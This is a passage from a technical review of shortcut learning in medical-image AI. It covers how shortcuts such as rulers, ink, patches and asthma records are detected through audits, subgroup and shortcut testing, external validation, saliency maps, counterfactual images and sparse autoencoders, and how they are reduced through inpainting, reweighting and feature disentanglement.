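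For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a simple predictor could predict the patient's age from the model's features. Most models fell between a network trained only to predict age, which was off by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age for everyone, which was off by 13.6. They also measured how much each model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with age, and calculated the correlation between this inequality and the age-prediction error. A negative correlation means that models with less information about age treated the ages more equally, which is the sign of a shortcut.

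To test the method, they also trained models on two altered versions of the data. In one version they dropped patients to widen the age gap between people with and without fluid, and in the other they dropped patients to close it.

| Training data | Age gap | AUC for fluid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
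| Balanced | close to none | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The method gave the correct answer each time. The skewed data produced by far the most unequal errors but also the highest AUC, so a developer choosing by AUC would have picked the worst of the three.

Brown and colleagues also showed that finding age in a model's features is little proof that the model uses age as a shortcut. They compared models whose features could all be used to predict a patient's age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

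In a second collection of X-rays, the team tested whether models used race when detecting an enlarged heart. Models whose features contained more information about race had more unequal errors (a correlation of 0.47; in this test, a positive correlation indicates a shortcut). Some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut did not improve accuracy.

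For the skin model, however, the team concluded that a shortcut was probably not the reason it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. The model could have used age as a shortcut, since patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions and the model's features contained plenty of information about age. But varying that information did not significantly change the inequality. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the model may have seen too few cases.

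That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast with the X-rays suggests. The correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.075), which just missed the usual threshold for significance. The correlation that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data was only slightly stronger, at −0.22, and just passed that threshold, so a weak age shortcut for acne remains quite possible.

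Shortcut testing also can't measure how strong a shortcut is, and unreliable figures for small subgroups can distort its results. It requires a recorded attribute and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product can't run the test.

### External validation

A hospital can always test a product on its own patients. This may be the most useful check for the hospital, but it is a poor way to identify a shortcut.

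Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, the product Winkler's team had used for the scale-bar experiment. The test took place at two clinics in Queensland, Australia, run by general practitioners who specialise in skin cancer. When the doctors suspected a melanoma, they photographed the lesion, removed it and sent it to a laboratory. They looked at the network's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decision.

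Of the 373 lesions, 114 were melanomas. The network flagged 72 of them, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and correctly left 139 of the other 259 lesions unflagged, a specificity of 53.7%. Its AUC was 0.602 at one clinic and 0.615 at the other. The same product had reached an AUC of 0.953 in Heidelberg on images without scale bars. Miller and colleagues list European and American studies of the product in which sensitivity ranged from 81.6% to 97.1% and specificity from 78.8% to 88.9%.

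A shortcut could cause a drop like this if the training images contained a cue that was missing in Queensland. But the cause is not established, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

The first is the choice of lesions. The study included only those that experienced doctors had found suspicious enough to remove, so the easy moles were missing. Suppose a network correctly classifies 880 of 1,000 harmless moles as harmless, a specificity of 88%. If 100 of the 1,000 look suspicious to a doctor and the network gets only 54 of those right, its specificity in a study like this one would be 54%, even though the network is the same.

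The stage of the cancers might explain the low sensitivity more easily than this does. Of the 114 melanomas, 85 were still confined to the top layer of the skin, and none of the others was more than a millimetre thick. Early melanomas have fewer of the features that make a cancer recognisable. The network did detect a larger share of the invasive melanomas (72.4%) than of the confined ones (60.0%), but with only 29 invasive cases, the difference could be due to chance.

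Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images don't represent Australian patients well. Nearly all the patients had fair skin, so dark skin can't be the reason, but many had spent years surfing or gardening. Heavily sun-damaged skin may be rare in the manufacturer's collection, though nobody outside the company can check.

Testing the network on equally thin melanomas and equally suspicious moles from a European clinic would show how much of the drop comes from the lesions. If a large gap remained, researchers could then look for differences in the cameras or the surrounding skin. Whatever the cause, the Queensland doctors have good reason not to rely on the product.

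A good result at a new hospital is also ambiguous, because external validation can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. The invented model that uses rulers had an AUC of 0.87 on its original collection, where 60% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones had a ruler beside them. Suppose those shares were 50% and 20% at a second hospital. The model's AUC there would be 0.85, and most developers would be very pleased with so small a drop. Tests at ten more hospitals with similar habits would be just as reassuring, but the model would still fail on phone photographs without rulers and at a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion.

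Bissoto and colleagues found this problem in real data. When they trained networks on the ISIC images with the lesion hidden and tested them on the atlas, the scores dropped but were still much better than chance, so both collections must have contained whatever the networks were using. DeGrave's team also found that some of the misleading signals in American COVID-19 X-rays were present in Spanish ones.

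The number of hospitals in a validation study therefore matters less than how they differ. To test whether a model relies on rulers, a developer would want one clinic that measures every mole or none. Choosing that clinic requires some idea of what the shortcut might be, and an audit or a conversation with clinic staff can help identify it.

### FDA and reporting guidance

Manufacturers in the United States have little binding guidance on any of this. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what documentation manufacturers should submit to show that an AI device is safe and effective, and how to manage its risks from design through use. It was still a draft in July 2026, marked "not for implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, the lower of two priority levels, though *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical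 robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes to an AI device that the manufacturer plans in advance. Such changes can include retraining a model on new data, which can introduce a new shortcut. In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before and after they reach the market.

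TRIPOD+AI sets out what researchers should report in a study of a diagnostic or prognostic model, and PROBAST-AI helps readers judge whether the study's design could have biased its results. Neither tests for shortcuts, so a team can report everything correctly about a model that relies on rulers. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) found no established checklist for judging public imaging datasets as training material, so it adapted one from these guidelines and other sources.

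Practice also lags behind the available methods. The studies of FDA-cleared devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed included limited subgroup analyses and often used small groups of similar patients.

### Would these checks have caught the asthma pattern?

Asthma should be easier to find than rulers, because the pneumonia records had a column for it. Drenkow and colleagues have audited similar data, the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, for a model that predicts death. An audit of the pneumonia records would have measured asthma's utility without extra labelling.

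But utility doesn't show whether a feature is associated with higher or lower risk. If half the patients have asthma, its utility is the same whether 7% of patients with asthma and 11% of those without it die, or the reverse. Asthma surprisingly appeared to lower the risk of death, but a doctor who saw it on a list of useful predictors would probably not suspect a problem, because asthma is expected to matter in pneumonia.

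Subgroup testing would have made the model look even better. In the invented example, it predicts a 7% risk of death for patients with asthma, and 7% of them die. A tester might notice that the model has poor sensitivity in this group because it gives low scores to the few who die. But this happens in any low-risk group, such as young adults, and would not be considered a fault there.

Shortcut testing might well find that this low sensitivity depends on the model's information about asthma. It would probably find the same for youth, which really does protect people. All these checks compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which already include the effect of care. They can show that a model uses asthma, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat the disease can decide that it shouldn't.

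The most promising check is to add asthma to a patient's record and show a doctor that the predicted risk goes down. Nobody reported running this check on the pneumonia network.

| Check | Ruler beside a skin lesion | Asthma in pneumonia records |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Yes, if somebody had labelled the rulers | Would list asthma as useful, without showing that it lowers the predicted risk |
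| Hiding what should matter | Would show that the background gives something away, but not what | Unlikely, since asthma is itself a medical fact that should matter |
| Subgroup testing | Yes, with labelled rulers and enough images | Unlikely, because predictions match the recorded deaths |
| Shortcut testing | Yes, with labelled rulers and a model the team can retrain | Possibly, but it would also flag factors that really lower the risk |
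| External validation | Only where clinics use rulers differently | Only where hospitals treat asthma differently |
| Same case with one detail changed | Yes, if somebody thought of rulers | Yes, if somebody tried asthma and a doctor saw the result |

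## Does looking inside the model expose a shortcut?

Most checks on data and predictions work only if somebody already suspects a particular shortcut, such as rulers, chest drains or asthma. A method that revealed what a model relies on could help developers identify shortcuts they hadn't thought of. For images, the usual tool is the saliency map, a type of heat map. The Stanford team concluded from such maps that its network ignored the background.

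### How a saliency map works

An image classifier turns a picture x into a score f(x) for each diagnosis. The simplest saliency map gives each pixel the value

S(i, j) = |∂f(x) / ∂x(i, j)|

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the melanoma score from 2.000 to 2.003, the gradient there is 0.3. Software computes the gradients for all pixels at once, much as it does for a network's weights during training, and displays the largest ones as bright spots over the picture.

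*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists many later variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of visual features instead of the pixels, which makes its maps coarse. In one chest X-ray network, that layer divides a 320-pixel-wide image into a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, far wider than a chest drain.

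A gradient measures how a tiny change in a pixel's brightness affects the score. Removing a ruler from the picture is a large change, and the gradients at the ruler's pixels may not predict how much that would change the score. The bright area may therefore not show whether the model relies on the tumour or the ruler.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on networks with known faults. They planted three shortcuts in training images of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, only children who had not reached puberty had the tag.

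The team first confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. They added the tag to images that a network had placed in another category and counted how often the network switched to the category linked to the tag. They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map in which only the tag was bright. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they are moderately similar.

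| Type of map | Hands: faulty network | Hands: sound network | Knees: faulty network | Knees: sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it, so a developer who saw a highlighted tag could not tell from the map whether the network used it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

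A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without one. For untagged hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of map from the faulty network were only weakly similar to those from the sound network, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer rarely has a sound copy of the same network for comparison, and maps of untagged images cannot show the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

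Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

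Among those who had been warned, only concept activation brought the median down to 2. In this method, a person names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the software measures how much the network's predictions depend on it. It also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. However, its evaluation also relies on comparing faulty networks with sound ones, and a hospital usually has only the network it bought.

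### Do the maps point to the disease?

A saliency map that is brightest over the diseased area is supposed to be reassuring. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven kinds of saliency map on X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same findings for comparison. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the first two radiologists' outline.

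Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the hardest to interpret. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The map may have failed to mark what the network was using, or the network may have inferred the device from something else, such as signs that staff had taken the X-ray at the bedside of a very ill patient. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the network or the map is responsible for a miss, so a miss alone doesn't establish that the network used a shortcut.

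Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps could at least warn of wrong answers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH, then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the image. If the maps were useful warnings, they should have been less concentrated on the chest for false alarms than for correct findings.

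In the NIH images, this measure separated correct findings from false alarms with an AUC of 0.484 for the convolutional network, no better than chance. The network's own confidence did better, at 0.646. In Hanoi, the AUC was 0.618 for the measure and 0.685 for confidence. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. A warning system tuned at the NIH therefore performed worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. Adding the maps to the confidence score did not raise its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site.

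Part of the reason is mathematical. In this kind of network, the values of the full map behind Grad-CAM add up to the score for the diagnosis, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map only shows how that score is spread over the image. A confident false alarm comes from areas of the chest that the network treats as strong evidence, just as a correct finding does.

This was a test for errors in general, many of which have nothing to do with shortcuts. It also could not detect a shortcut inside the chest, because a map centred on a chest drain would count as plausible.

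### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly accurate map would not settle whether the network relies on a shortcut. If the bright area covers a mole, the network might be using the mole's border, its colour or the ink drawn across it. If it covers a collapsed lung, the network might be using the lung or the drain in front of it. A change in lighting affects the whole picture, so no single spot on a map could represent it.

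A network can also process part of a picture without using it for the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a kind of network that divides a picture into patches and uses many "attention heads" to control how much information it takes from each patch. They found one head that concentrated on the top left corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, apparently because of text printed there. When they digitally erased the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those images and hardly changed in the others.

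Switching off the head in a chest X-ray classifier changed the diagnosis in only 5% of images, and about equally often whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Switching off two other suspicious heads as well raised this to 10%, again with no significant difference between the two groups of images. The focus on the corner looks like a shortcut, but these tests did not show that the diagnoses depended on it.

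Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must also carry the information about the text. A simpler explanation is that the classifier hardly uses the text. The head already behaved this way in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned any link between hospital text and disease. The head may just respond to sharp contrast. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test more directly whether the classifier relies on it.

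### Can clinicians spot a biased model from its explanation?

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

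Each clinician first saw two cases without AI. For the next six, they also saw a model's predictions, which were deliberately biased in three cases. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | about 76% |
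| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | about 64% |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased model, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the full loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who sees only a few cases has little chance to notice that a model treats all its oldest patients alike. A developer who reviews hundreds of heat maps might do better, though the study did not test that. Banerjee and colleagues add that shortcuts are particularly hard to find with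 heat maps when the person reading them lacks the relevant medical knowledge.

### Changing the picture until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a real picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. If lightening a mole changes the label from "malignant" to "benign", the classifier was using the mole's darkness. Unlike a saliency map, a counterfactual image shows what changed as well as where.

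DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five skin-cancer classifiers: two phone apps, two models from academic research, and one that imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. They described the work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

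The audit had three steps:

1. For each classifier, the team trained a generative model to redraw a skin image in two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Training rewarded versions that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and differed only in ways that affected the classifier's answer.
2. They discarded pairs that had visible flaws or did not produce the intended answers.
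3. Two dermatologists separately examined thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they could see in their own words.

The dermatologists found both sensible and doubtful influences.

| Difference between the two versions | Usual effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
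| Darker lesion | More malignant | Dermatologists use it too |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Dermatologists use it too |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies | May reflect sun exposure, but not in melanoma guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | More benign in dermoscopic images, mixed in ordinary photographs | May only show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker picture | Varies | Almost certainly a result of lighting or camera settings |
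| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Could reflect lighting, skin colour or both |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, so none of them relied only on the background. But for one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs of dermoscopic images.

The generative models might have introduced misleading changes, so the team checked the pinkness result separately. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 real images, changing nothing else. One classifier gave pinker images lower cancer scores, by as much as 0.17, while another gave them higher scores. A different camera setting could therefore change a patient's result.

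DeepDerm, the classifier whose scores fell, is a reconstruction of the Stanford network, trained on the original data. DeGrave and colleagues do not include rulers among the influential features they describe for it. This is some evidence against a strong ruler effect, but it doesn't settle whether the original network relied on rulers, because DeepDerm is only a copy. The team also warns that the audit provides little information about objects that rarely appear in the images examined.

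The dermatologists also could report only what they could see and describe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can exploit signals that people don't notice, like the slight differences in equipment that Bissoto's group suspected. How often a difference appears is a poor measure of how much it influences the network, because a faint change may have a large effect.

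The method requires access to the classifier, which some developers refused to give the team. Other researchers have since used counterfactual images for retinal scans, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, and for pathology models, in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026).

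### Naming the concepts inside a network

Another approach breaks a network's internal calculations into parts that people can name. At each layer, the network represents a picture as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one thing, such as a rib or a tube, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains how it converts the activations x into a list of features f, most of them zero. A standard version does this in two steps:

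f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fₖ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each remaining feature will stand for one recognisable thing. To find out what that is, they look at the images in which the feature is strongest.

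Unlike concept activation, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance. It could reveal a feature for chest drains, and a developer who saw that feature contributing to a prediction of "collapsed lung" would know what to investigate.

In medicine, researchers have so far mostly shown that the features can be interpreted. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a chest X-ray model and had another AI model name the features. By their measures, the features were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images. With only ten features, they recovered up to 87.8% of the original models' performance on later tasks, and a language model could describe specific features.

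Those results don't show that the method finds shortcuts. A shortcut might account for some of the performance that the ten features didn't recover. A feature's short label can also omit some of what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "upper left lung" might also respond to drains.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire came closer to a real test in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used a sparse autoencoder to search automatically for misleading concepts in a chest X-ray model, in a setting where a misleading signal was correlated with the diagnosis. When they trained the model not to rely on the concepts they found, accuracy in the group where it did worst reached the highest level possible. This is good evidence that the search found the right concepts, though a shortcut in ordinary hospital data may be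 weaker and harder to isolate.

Even a clear feature for drains would show only that the network can recognise them. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on that feature, a developer has to change or remove it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Models that people can read

A GA2M calculates its predictions directly from its curves, so the curves show exactly how the model works. Doctors can review the curves once and then use the predictions without checking an explanation for every patient. A readable rule also revealed the asthma pattern when nobody was looking for it, which saliency maps failed to do in the test with planted shortcuts.

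This works only if doctors read the curves correctly and agree about what to do with them. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested this with 12 doctors at a German university hospital. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and chose eight of its 68 terms, four that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

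The doctors answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about the curves correctly. Guessing alone would give 50%, so 83% is about what they would have scored if they had known two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They did about as well on curves that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others, and they typically felt certain they had understood.

However, the doctors hardly agreed on which curves belonged in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards. Some doctors accepted odd curves and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others wanted only curves that matched what they knew. The study is small, with 12 doctors and eight curves, but it suggests that one reviewer might remove an asthma term that another would keep.

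Reading each curve separately can also mislead. The intensive-care model had curves for both the total score on a coma scale and the three scores that make it up. No single curve shows the full effect of a patient's coma, so a doctor has to read them together. The pneumonia model has the same problem with asthma and the count of diseases.

A curve can look medically correct and still be wrong for the decision. In the invented example where a hospital puts half of its asthma patients in intensive care, 15% of all its asthma patients die, compared with 11% of other patients. A GA2M trained there would add about 0.36 to the risk score for asthma. A doctor would probably approve the curve, because asthma is expected to raise the risk. But 25% of the asthma patients would die if sent home, so a model for deciding whom to send home should add about 0.99. The original asthma term attracted attention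 only because good care had reduced deaths enough to make it negative.

Making a model readable can also lower its accuracy. With 714 inputs, the GA2M for intensive care had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network's 0.870. But it had 714 curves and more than 254,000 possible pair terms, far too many to review. The team cut the inputs to 34 and kept only 34 pair terms, which lowered the AUC to 0.850.

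A GA2M for photographs would have too many terms to read. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so the model would need that many curves and could have about 36 billion pair terms. More importantly, a curve is readable only if its input means the same thing for every patient. Age does, but the pixel in row 100 and column 100 may show a mole in one picture, healthy skin in the next and a ruler in a third. A dermatologist would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel's brightness, and terms that combine only two pixels could not describe a ruler.

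Developers could instead have a neural network measure things that doctors recognise, such as the number of colours in a lesion, and put those measurements into a GA2M. Features from a sparse autoencoder could also be used as inputs. The final calculation would then be readable, but the network making the measurements might still, for example, count violet ink as one of the lesion's colours.

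## Can a shortcut be removed once it is found?

A developer who finds that a network relies on ink or rulers can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. Cropping marks out of every new picture by hand, as Winkler's team did with ink, is too much work for routine use. Most researchers instead try to build a network that gives the right answer with the mark still in the picture.

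### Painting out coloured patches

Some clinics place an oval coloured patch on the skin beside a lesion to calibrate the colours in the photograph. Nauta and colleagues studied a set of ISIC images in which 46% of the benign lesions had such a patch and none of the malignant ones did. A network trained on these images can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, and may then miss a cancer that has a patch beside it. This is more dangerous than learning to associate rulers with cancer, which may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

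The team trained a standard network and then edited the test images. They pasted patches beside 361 malignant lesions and painted over the patches in the benign images, using a second network that fills gaps with matching skin. They then painted the patches out of the training images too and retrained the classifier.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch (sensitivity) | 88.6% | 83.9% |
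| Malignant, patch pasted in (sensitivity) | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, with patch (specificity) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted out (specificity) | 78.8% | 99.3% |

Of the 361 cancers, the original network detected about 320 without a patch and only 69 with one. Retraining raised the number detected with a patch to 185, but the network still missed almost half.

The likely reason is that the retrained network had never seen a patch, so it had not learned to ignore one. To check whether the pasted patches were hiding something important, Nauta and colleagues painted plain skin over the same areas, and this did not lower the scores nearly as much. The patches lowered the retrained network's score for 93% of the cancers, so if unfamiliarity is the explanation, an unfamiliar mark can push scores consistently in one direction. That would make the Heidelberg network's false alarms even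 weaker evidence that it had learned to associate ink with melanoma.

Painting out can also introduce a new shortcut, because only benign training images now contain painted areas. Nauta and colleagues saw no strong sign of this, but there is a hint of it in how much sensitivity fell when they painted over random areas of patch-free test images. It fell more for the retrained network (from 86.8% to 79.3%) than for the original (from 90.2% to 87.0%). If the problem arises, they suggest painting over random areas of other training images as well.

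### Rebalancing and reweighting

Developers can also keep the marks and change how much each image counts in training. In the invented collection of 1,000 skin images, rulers appear in 60% of the malignant images and 15% of the benign ones. If each of the 120 benign images with a ruler counts as four images, and each of the other 680 benign images counts as a little less than half an image, images with rulers carry 60% of the weight in both classes. The weighted chance of cancer is then 20% with or without a ruler, so using the ruler no longer lowers the loss. Rebalancing has the same effect by repeating some images or leaving some out.

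Neither method works if a combination is missing altogether. Reweighting would not have helped with the coloured patches, because there were no malignant images with a patch to weight more heavily. If there are only a few such images, the network may just memorise them.

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a medical device in the picture. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no device. Reweighting raised it from 35.6% to 71.0% and raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.888. Their own method, which trains a network to produce similar features for X-rays that differ only in whether a device is present, did slightly better, at 73.0% and 0.889.

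Their result for rulers in 32,692 skin images looks much worse. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%. Most of the drop in average accuracy probably has little to do with rulers. Cancer is so rare in this collection that a model can be right about 98% of the time by calling every lesion benign. Reweighting gave the few cancers as much influence as the many benign lesions, so the model flagged far more lesions of both kinds as cancer. The AUC fell only from 0.863 to 0.835.

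### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Other methods change a network's training objective. The benchmark by Müller and Berens compared several that aim to keep information about the shortcut out of the features used for diagnosis, which is called feature disentanglement.

In one approach, adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the shortcut, such as the patient's sex, from the network's features. The network is trained to minimise

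L(disease) − λ L(sex)

where each L is a prediction loss and λ sets how much the second term matters. The minus sign rewards the network when the second classifier fails, which pushes it to discard information about sex.

The other methods divide the features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the shortcut, and minimise

L(disease and sex) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Müller and Berens tried three measures: distance correlation, mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how the values in the two parts are distributed.

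They used handwritten digits, the chest X-rays in which sex predicted fluid around the lungs 95% of the time, and the eye scans with an equally misleading noise pattern. The table gives AUCs on medical test images in which the link was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

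| Training method | Chest X-rays: AUC | Eye scans: AUC | Sex recovered from chest features | Training time for chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 minutes |
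| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 minutes |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 minutes |

The best methods overall were mutual information and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing. Mutual information was slow, though, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with one minute for ordinary training. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as either method, with differences no larger than the variation between training runs. However, the features learned with rebalancing alone still contained more information about sex, which could matter if the network were later adapted to another task.

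The distance correlation penalty barely helped with the chest X-rays until the team added rebalancing. A likely reason is that sex and disease were correlated in the training images. Even features that measured only the disease would then have been correlated with sex, so the penalty would have discouraged them too. Rebalancing removes the correlation between sex and disease, so the penalty no longer discourages those features.

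Adversarial training has also had some success with rulers and ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei applied it to the networks they had trained on deliberately skewed skin images. The best version for rulers raised the AUC on images with a ruler from 0.831 to 0.958, still below the 0.999 on plain images. A different version worked best for ink, raising the AUC from 0.902 to 0.957. When the team used the same techniques to remove traces of the camera, some networks improved and others got worse, so a developer can't assume that a version that works on one shortcut will work on another.

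### Several shortcuts at once

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual-information method to several shortcuts at once. Its network keeps one group of features for the diagnosis and one for each named shortcut, and training penalizes mutual information between the diagnosis features and all the shortcut features together. Training also adjusts the weight of each task so that the shortcuts, which are easier to learn than the diagnosis, don't dominate training.

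In one experiment, networks had to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. The team selected the training scans so that both the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan predicted the age group 90% of the time. When the team reversed both links in the test scans, an ordinary network was right only 27.2% of the time. An earlier version of MIMM-X, which could handle only one of the two shortcuts, was right 45.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. MIMM-X, which handles both, was right 82.8% of the time.

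Rebalancing reached 81.9% on the same test. On scans where neither shortcut predicted age, it scored 87.3% and MIMM-X scored 82.6%. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, the two were almost equal. MIMM-X's main advantage is that it works with the original data, whereas rebalancing the brain scans more than tripled the number of training examples. Since rebalancing is simple and performed well in both studies, a team that has labelled its shortcuts should probably try it first.

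### Learning from a specialist teacher

Boland and colleagues designed a method to avoid labeling the shortcut in every training image. They first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then trains on the large, flawed collection, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers of both networks also predict the disease, and the student is penalized for differing from the teacher in these predictions as well as in its final answer.

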